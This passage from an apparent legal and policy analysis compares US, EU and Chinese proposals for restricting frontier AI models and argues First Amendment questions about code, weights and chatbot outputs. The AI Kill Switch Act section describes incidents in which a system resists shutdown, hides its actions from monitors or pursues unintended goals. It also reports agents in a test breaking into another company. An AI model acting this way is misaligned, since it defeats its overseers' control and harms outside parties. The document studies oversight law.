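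In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises this design because detailed technical standards written into a statute would soon go out of date. One weakness is that the company pays the organisation that judges it. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules. It also requires the government to revoke an organisation's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. But the organisation can be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

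The Secretary can suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The June draft covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the July bill adds cyber weapons, which were officials' concern with Fable 5.

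The bill's standard is looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable chance of disaster. The Secretary could therefore argue that Osprey presents such a risk today even if nobody expects an attack for a year. A company would reply that this reading gives the word "imminent" no effect.

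The argument that Anthropic had with the government in June could also arise under the bill. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", so Osprey's company could point out that a free Chinese model gives the same help. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model. The Secretary could cite that as evidence that Congress did not want companies to justify one dangerous model by pointing to another.

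Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Osprey on 1 March. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice by explaining in writing why the danger is too imminent for it. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, where the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. If the company applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The provisional order lapses by 15 April, so by then the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings or let the company release the model. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

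An order must describe what would lift it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets those conditions. Congress receives a copy within three days. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The Secretary can also limit an order to particular users or ways of getting access, which would allow restrictions on anonymous foreign customers without shutting out a Canadian engineer. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

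The protections are weakest in the first weeks. The Secretary, or a hearing officer whom the Secretary picks, decides whether the Secretary's own order was justified. No court can review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until a final one replaces it. The June restrictions lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill they could have come and gone without any judge asking whether the evidence was good enough. The bill lets courts hear claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, but it is less clear that this covers a claim about one particular order. (A later section considers how strictly courts would judge a statute of this kind.)

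An order could stop the company from publishing Osprey's weights, because the bill defines deployment to include making a model available for copying. An order issued after publication would achieve much less. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office emphasises that these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could then no longer send a letter like the June one for that reason, but it might still send one citing concerns about foreign military intelligence, one of the grounds it gave in June.

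The clause also protects only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bill lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Heron's company would therefore get neither a hearing under the bill nor any protection from an export control letter. The gap could be large, because Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has written that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than the threshold.

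The bill's preemption clause has no expiry date. It bars states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks, and the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets in their summary. The clause does not list a plain ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Read literally, the bill would therefore displace New York's disclosure duties but leave the state free to pass the release ban it had dropped. A developer would surely argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

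The House referred HB9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee, and the bill was still pending in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Shutting down a model after an incident

Also on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down a system and cut off its users, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

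The bill covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, provided the company offers the system to others through an API or similar service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A company that only posts weights for download would therefore seem to fall outside the bill, which makes some sense because it runs no service that could be switched off.

The Secretary can act only after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred, so the bill could not be used to hold back Osprey before its release. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The other kinds require no damage. They occur when a system interferes with a shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last kind could cover an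 agent that does something odd but harmless. The main check on the Secretary is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. An order might only slow the system or suspend one account.

The Fable 5 behavior that worried officials would probably not have qualified, because the bill is mostly about models that act without being asked and Fable 5 was doing what Amazon's researchers had asked. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to what the bill covers. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents had been in a test environment, but the test was arguably no longer controlled once they had broken into another company.

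The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied and the company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act, a shutdown order has no expiry date. Ignoring one could cost $20 million a day. If Congress passed both bills as written, companies would argue that the FRONTIER Act's provision making it the only route overrides some of these shutdown orders. Congress would do well to settle that in the text.

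### The Senate's proposals

A bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would make the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 mandatory. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) described it in July as creating a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. But *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the government would not have to approve the release and could not make the company fix anything. After the 21 days, Osprey's company could release the model even if the agency had raised serious concerns.

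That gives the government less formal power than the FRONTIER Act, but perhaps almost as much influence. An official who learned of a serious danger on day ten could warn the hospitals and banks most at risk, or use another legal power while the weights were still on the company's servers. In July, the Congressional Research Service described the choice for Congress as whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require testing before release. On 29 September, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made review mandatory.

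Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would go further than Warner's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block models it judges unsafe. Companies could challenge decisions in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. By 14 September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have.

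Cruz has said the talks concern biological and nuclear threats. If the final bill addressed only those threats, it would not cover the hacking abilities that led to the June order. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who thought this was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could do serious harm across the EU's market. Heron and Osprey are both presumed to pose this risk because they are above the act's compute threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

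Article 55 requires the company to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. The company must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders. It does not need the Commission's permission to release the model. It can show that it complies by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

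Developers of open-source models do not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it does not cover open frontier models.

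Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company commits to fixing the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

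These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Companies that had a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

Article 93 allows the Commission to demand that a company reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It sets no separate test for a withdrawal, except that any request must be "necessary and appropriate". A company that objected would therefore rely heavily on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression and information in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. The EU can limit these rights, but only by law, without destroying their essence, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

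A court asks whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. If the Commission ordered Heron off the European market because of one jailbreak, the company would argue that a better filter would have been enough. That argument would be weaker if the company had already tried two filters and both had failed.

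An argument based on business freedom alone is unlikely to win. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive rights to football matches to let its rivals show short news extracts, and to charge them no more than the extra costs directly incurred in providing access. The court held that governments may limit business freedom in many ways for the public good. It also gave weight to the public's interest in receiving information, which could help a company whose model millions of people use to find things out.

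### China

China controls releases to its own public more tightly than the United States or the EU. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images and other content for people in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under the measures, this is a filing, but companies treat it as an approval and wait for the regulator before they launch.

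The assessment mainly concerns what a model says, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass. Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The forbidden content includes discrimination, violations of privacy and calls to overthrow the socialist system.

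The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model but does not offer it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train Osprey without this approval if it used the model only internally or sold it only abroad.

China regulates exports separately, through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence from the commerce authorities. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the government added to the catalogue algorithms that recommend content based on users' data, along with some AI technology for interacting with people. The change gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

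China can require a licence to sell a recommendation algorithm, and it could try to require one for the weights of a frontier model. Like American officials, it would have to act before the weights were published. A licence rule that Beijing adopted now could cover Moonshot's next model but not the copies of Kimi K3 already abroad.

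## Whether code, weights and outputs count as speech

China can require a licence to export an algorithm without first deciding whether the algorithm is speech. American officials who tried the same with Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, would have to comply with the First Amendment. Judges first ask whether the amendment covers what the government wants to restrict. If it does not, the free speech challenge fails. Otherwise, the government must justify the restriction, and it sometimes succeeds.

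No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech, and the judge in the best-known case about a chatbot's answers left open whether those answers are speech. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases about encryption programs, DVD software and files for printing guns. Each of those rulings binds only part of the country, because a federal appeals court, or circuit, sets the law for its own group of states unless the Supreme Court decides the issue.

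### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, anyone who wanted to post encryption software online needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to share its source code and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Bernstein sued and won in the trial court, which treated even object code, the version that a computer executes, as protected language.

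In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. The majority held that encryption source code is expressive as cryptographers use it, because they write it for one another to read, test and criticise. It expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge thought the source code was a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

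The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then let Bernstein post his work, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning, but an AI company could not rely on it as binding precedent, even in a San Francisco court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption source code on a website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that a printed textbook chapter containing such code needed no licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained the controlled software. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. A court then considers what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons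 under intermediate scrutiny, the middle level of constitutional test.

The court did not decide whether the export rules passed that test, because Commerce had just amended them. It sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider. *Junger* established that source code is protected speech in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but it did not strike down an export control.

The third case concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, who had posted it online, under a copyright statute that bans trafficking in such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English, and that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven. But the court upheld an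 order barring Corley from posting DeCSS, because the statute applied to what the program made a computer do, not to what a programmer might learn by reading it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had represented Bernstein, argued in a brief in a later case that *Corley* had wrongly invented a category of "functional" speech with less protection than other speech (EFF 2003). The worry is reasonable, because nearly all code does something and so could fall into that category. But if courts could never count a program's function against it, the government would find it as hard to ban a computer virus as a pamphlet.

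### Files for printing guns

The next round of cases began in May 2013, when a Texas group called Defense Distributed released plans for the Liberator, the first working 3D-printed handgun. Days later, the State Department ordered the group to take the files down. It said the files were technical data under the arms export rules, and that posting them on the open internet exported them to foreigners.

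Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked to post the files while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016. It reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were online, whereas a delay in publishing them would do only temporary harm. A court could say the same of Heron's weights. The majority expressly declined to decide whether the files were speech. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (von Sohsten, 2026), the dissent accused the majority of letting the government restrain lawful, unclassified information by invoking national security. The government settled in 2018. A State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

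New Jersey then made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed challenged that law too, and lost on 12 February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the court agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code. However, it held that judges cannot assume coverage, because all code is functional. The person challenging a law must show that the particular use of code the law burdens communicates ideas.

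A court decides that by looking at the technical nature of the code (such as whether it is source code or object code), how people use it, who is communicating with whom or what, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The judges did not apply this test to the gun files. The complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but did not explain what the files conveyed or which of them the law covered. The trial court had offered Defense Distributed a chance to add those facts, but Defense Distributed declined.

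The ruling therefore leaves open whether files for printing a gun are speech. Everytown Law, a gun control group that had supported New Jersey, goes further and claims in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* that the court's logic fully applies to the code that prints guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) treats the ruling as good news for technology companies because another appeals court has now confirmed that code can be speech. That is true, but these companies now have to prove their case with facts about who reads their code and why.

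Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considers the code's function too early. Under *Junger*, a court considers function only after it has found that the First Amendment applies, so the government always has to defend its rule. In the Third Circuit, the code's function can end the case before the government has to do so. Blackman and Flores add that a federal trial court in Florida adopted the new test within two weeks.

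The courts do disagree, but the difference matters most when the code has few human readers. The two approaches would usually give the same result for a program that professors write for their students, but the choice between them could decide a case about a file of numbers like Heron's weights. New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), but the justices asked it to, and it filed its opposition on 25 November. The Supreme Court's docket showed no decision a week later.

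### What is wrong with "code is speech"

These cases support what Rozenshtein argues, that something can be speech even though it is code. This is a more modest claim than "code is speech", which is how campaigners and technology companies often sum up the cases. A judge still has to ask whether the government is restricting the code because of what it communicates to people or because of what it makes a machine do.

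Suppose Heron's company publishes a short program that shows other researchers how the company trained the model. If officials banned the program because foreign engineers might learn the method from reading it, they would be restricting its meaning. Banning a program that locks up hospital computers until the hospital pays a ransom would restrict its function, even though a student could learn something from the code. Export controls on "technology" are awkward here because they target information, and therefore what people learn.

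The legal scholar Orin Kerr made the best-known objection to *Junger* soon after the court decided it. Suppose somebody has designed a new padlock, and the best way to explain how it works is to let another person take one apart. By the reasoning in *Junger*, the padlock is then an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. Kerr pointed out that this is true of everything. Robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody thinks the First Amendment protects it. The Third Circuit adopted this argument in February, including the bank robbery example.

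Kerr's objection shows that *Junger* gave too broad a reason, but source code may still differ from a padlock. Programmers write it in a language with fixed meanings, and other programmers read it. According to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), another scholar, Lee Tien, thinks the First Amendment should presumptively cover communication in which a speaker wants a hearer to understand something through the conventional meaning of the words. On that view, Bernstein was speaking to other cryptographers, while the padlock's designer was not speaking to anyone. Tien's view would give much weaker support for treating a model's weights as speech, because they are not in a language that engineers can read.

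### Weights

Rozenshtein argues that weights are clearly not speech. Civil society groups and academics had told the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the source code cases. Rozenshtein replied that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas they use weights to make a computer produce answers. To illustrate this, he prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can learn nothing from the weights, a list of numbers, without running the model or analysing it with other software.

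Weights might count as scientific data, which may be protected even when the raw numbers mean nothing to a reader. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training text. But people use them mainly as part of the instructions to a machine, rather than as a description of that text.

In a later article, Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, added that a developer who publishes weights has almost no control over, or understanding of, what they might communicate. An automated process sets the weights, not a human, and no human can read them. The professors noted that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin to work out what was happening inside a medium-sized model.

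The lawyer Michel Paradis disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights encode an enormous collection of human speech, and people choose what goes into that collection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, so the weights carry a point of view that somebody selected.

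Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether the laws were valid. But it said that a company engages in expressive activity when it presents a curated collection of other people's speech, and that using algorithms to do this does not remove First Amendment protection. Paradis sees no reason to treat curating text for a model differently, and concludes that laws aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

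Paradis points out that almost all digital speech is unreadable until a machine decodes it. Nobody can hear a song by looking at the pits on a compact disc, for example. This is a good reply to the claim that weights are not speech because people cannot read them. *Corley* supports it, since the court said that how easily people can understand a work is irrelevant.

This reply is weaker against the point about authorship. A disc plays the song that the musicians recorded, but Heron's weights produce an answer that depends on the user's question and that nobody put into the weights. Paradis acknowledges that models do not reproduce their source faithfully, but says this does not matter under existing doctrine, because the First Amendment also protects music and nonsense verse that convey no particular idea. A composer still chooses the notes, though, and offers them to an audience. Apart from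 the ability to run Heron, it is hard to say what Heron's company offers the recipient of 400 billion numbers.

The curation argument is stronger, but its strength depends on the rule. If Congress told Heron's company to leave certain newspapers out of its training data, it would interfere directly with an editorial choice. China does something like this when its regulators check that models express approved ideas. An order to keep Heron's weights private because the model is good at breaking into computers has little to do with anyone's point of view. The company may never have set out to teach the model that skill, just as Anthropic didn't set out to teach it to Mythos Preview. Heron's users also never see the text selected for training, whereas social media users see the posts a site has selected.

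Paradis could answer that an order against publishing the weights suppresses the whole collection, whatever the order's reason, just as banning an encyclopedia because of one article suppresses every article in it. The comparison is less convincing because people don't open a weights file to read its contents.

Under the Third Circuit's test, the same file could count as speech in one situation and not in another. If Heron's company copies the weights to a data centre in Singapore to give customers there faster answers, one machine is sending instructions to another and no human is learning anything from them. If a university posts the weights of a small model for other researchers to study how it represents grammar, people are at least examining the file. Kerr would compare this to taking a padlock apart. A judge might still see a scientific exchange, particularly if the university published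 a paper that others could not check without the weights. Rozenshtein also allows an exception for somebody who posts weights to protest against AI regulation, although the government could still restrict the posting if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

On the existing cases, Rozenshtein has the better argument about a private transfer of a frontier model's weights, and the dispute over publishing them is closer. But when BIS listed weights in 2025, it treated them as technology, meaning information. The government would have trouble reconciling that position with an argument in another case that weights are only machine instructions. It could avoid the inconsistency by calling the weights software, but the exception for object code might then prevent it from restricting access by foreign engineers inside the United States.

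### Outputs

Unlike its weights, most of Heron's answers are in plain English, and a reader who did not know their source would call them speech. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that his conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused his death. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

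The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred such claims, as it had against other media. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, refused. She wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that they were. She said only that the company had not yet persuaded her, so Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported a finding that language models are not speech.

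The company had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has protected as speech since 2011. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, the judge was not convinced, because humans speak to players through a game's characters and it was unclear whether anyone speaks through a chatbot in the same way.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and argued in a brief that she had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, took a similar view in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The case later settled, so neither a trial nor an appeal resolved the question. Even a final ruling by one trial judge would not have bound other judges.

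FIRE is right that the Supreme Court has traditionally extended protection to new media, including films, the internet and video games, and has been reluctant to exclude a medium because it is unfamiliar. But in each of those cases a person had made the film, the web page or the game. When Heron answers a question, nobody at the company has chosen the words or knows that Heron has produced them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein's argument about weights applies at least in part to these answers, because no person wrote them, although people can read them.

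The company has some influence over the answer. It trains Heron to refuse certain requests and to discuss subjects such as politics in a particular tone. If Heron declines to write propaganda because its developers decided it should, the refusal looks much like an editorial policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a similar problem in *Moody*. Blackman and Flores quote her remark that an algorithm may "simply implement" an expressive choice that humans have made. But she also asked whether the legal conclusion might change if a company let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful. The company's claim that the answer is its own speech weakens as Heron makes more of the choice.

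For the outputs that worry governments most, the question in *Garcia* may matter little. *Corley* lists earlier rulings in which courts refused to protect instructions for breaking the tax laws and for building an explosive device, but protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sexual practice. The Third Circuit adds that a law against distributing ransomware is not unconstitutional just because somebody wrote the code. A rule that required Heron to block working attack programs would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld, even if a court held that Heron's answers are generally speech. It would be harder to defend a rule that stopped Heron from explaining how a well-known attack works, because textbooks explain the same thing.

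When Heron works as an agent, some of its outputs are commands that go to other computers and never reach a person. The Third Circuit reads *Corley* as holding that what a programmer communicates to a computer is never protected. The Second Circuit had earlier ruled against the seller of a program that told customers when to trade currency futures. It found that the program was not speech in that setting, because it was meant to produce trades without engaging the customer's mind or will. An agent that breaks into a network on its own is even further from speech, since it has no customer to advise.

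### Access

A person who uses Heron has a separate claim, because the Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. This claim does not depend on whether a machine or its maker is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The law violated the First Amendment rights of the Americans to whom the material was addressed, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no such rights to assert.

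Judge Conway applied this idea in *Garcia*. The Free Speech Center notes that she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". This fits a little awkwardly with her refusal to say that the chatbots produce speech at all, but the company still got further by relying on its users' rights than on its own.

People also use Heron to speak, for example when they draft letters to senators, translate articles or check the facts in a blog post. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, although ink itself is not speech. Rozenshtein similarly argues that the government could not ban the sale of a video game on the ground that its object code is unreadable, because the ban would stop people from playing it. So a judge could agree with Rozenshtein that weights are not speech and still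 find that an order taking Heron away from the public burdens its users' rights.

The government would reply that users have plenty of other models, so losing one barely affects what they can read or write. This reply is more convincing for someone who wants help with a letter than for a security researcher who needs the strongest model available. It is also unclear how much the alternatives matter, because the Court in *Lamont* found that even having to return a card to get the mail was too great a burden on the addressee.

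Users' rights do less to stop the government from requiring that weights stay private, because most users, as Rozenshtein points out, never need the weights. The best objection would come from users whom the API cannot serve, such as a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or a scientist who studies the model's internal workings.

Whether foreign users can bring a First Amendment claim also depends on where they are. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, so a customer in Lyon could not bring a claim over losing Heron. A Canadian engineer living in San Francisco could, because the amendment protects foreigners who live in the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models applied to both groups. Americans lost access too, but to bring a claim they would first have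 to show that the government, not Anthropic, was responsible, the obstacle Legion LegalTech faced.

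## Prior restraint and how strictly courts would review a restriction

Even if a court holds that the First Amendment protects the weights, answers or users of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, the government can still win if it has a good enough reason for the restriction. How good the reason must be depends mainly on why officials are restricting the model and whether they act before the company releases it. No court appears to have applied these rules to a frontier model, so lawyers must argue from cases about newspapers, films, terrorism and TikTok.

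### How judges choose a test

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and closely fits that interest ("narrow tailoring"). Governments rarely meet this standard. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech. The restriction must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to be the least restrictive rule that would work.

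Judges choose between the tests by deciding whether the rule is content-based, a distinction the Supreme Court restated in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). A rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A rule that looks neutral also counts as content-based if officials cannot justify it without referring to what people say, or if they adopted it because they disagreed with a message. For example, a city's ban on all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. If the city bans only loudspeakers used to criticise the mayor, judges will apply strict scrutiny and almost certainly strike the ban down.

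Some acts are partly speech and partly conduct. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). It held that the government may regulate such an act if it has the constitutional power to do so, the rule furthers an important interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the side effect on speech is no greater than that interest requires. The government wanted people to keep their cards so that it could run the draft, an interest unrelated to O'Brien's message. Judges now treat the *O'Brien* test as nearly the same as intermediate scrutiny.

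Officials who restrict Heron would argue that they object to what it can do to a hospital's computers, regardless of the ideas it expresses. Courts have often accepted similar arguments about software. Mark and Scher cite a 2022 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on the copyright statute that the film studios had used in *Corley*. The judges accepted that the statute might make some things harder to express in code, but held that it did not target expression. In an earlier case, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges in 2008.

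The company would reply that Heron produces text, and that officials must read an answer to tell whether it is dangerous. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that most current proposals for regulating AI are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. Barthold's examples include bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, and those rules do concern what a chatbot tells people. A rule about working attack code is easier to defend as content-neutral, because the code can harm a hospital even if nobody reads it.

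The government might also argue that neither test applies. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York had closed an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Heron's company would reply that a bookshop can sell books without prostitution, but Heron uses the same skills to write attack programs as it does to write everything else. In *TikTok*, the justices acknowledged that they had no clear framework for such cases and assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

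### Stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before anyone publishes it. Judges distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees the blocked speech and cannot judge whether officials were right to block it.

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had used a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications to shut down a newspaper that accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 and said that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints of this kind. But it allowed exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

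In 1971, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. The majority agreed only on a short opinion, which held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and every justice also wrote separately.

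Mark and Scher say the test is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which only Justice Byron White joined, so they are a guide to the majority's thinking but not a binding rule. White also stressed that Congress had not authorised such restraints. If Congress passed a statute specifically allowing officials to stop the release of models like Heron, the government would start from a stronger position than it had in 1971.

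A court blocked an article in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop it. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that information destructive enough to kill many people could also end free speech, and ordered the magazine not to publish. About six months later, a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

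Officials trying to stop the publication of Heron's weights would rely heavily on *Progressive*. They could fairly call the damage irreparable, since nobody can recall the copies. Calling it direct and immediate would be harder, because somebody has to download Heron and decide to attack a hospital with it. Warren thought the bomb article met Stewart's standard even though a country might have needed years to use it, but few hacking attacks are comparable to a nuclear war. Publication elsewhere could also undercut the government's case, as it did in *Progressive*. If a Chinese company posts an equally capable model while the lawyers are still arguing about Heron, an order blocking Heron's release would prevent little harm.

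### What a licensing scheme needs

A licensing rule is also a prior restraint, because nobody may publish until an official agrees. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's film censors. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

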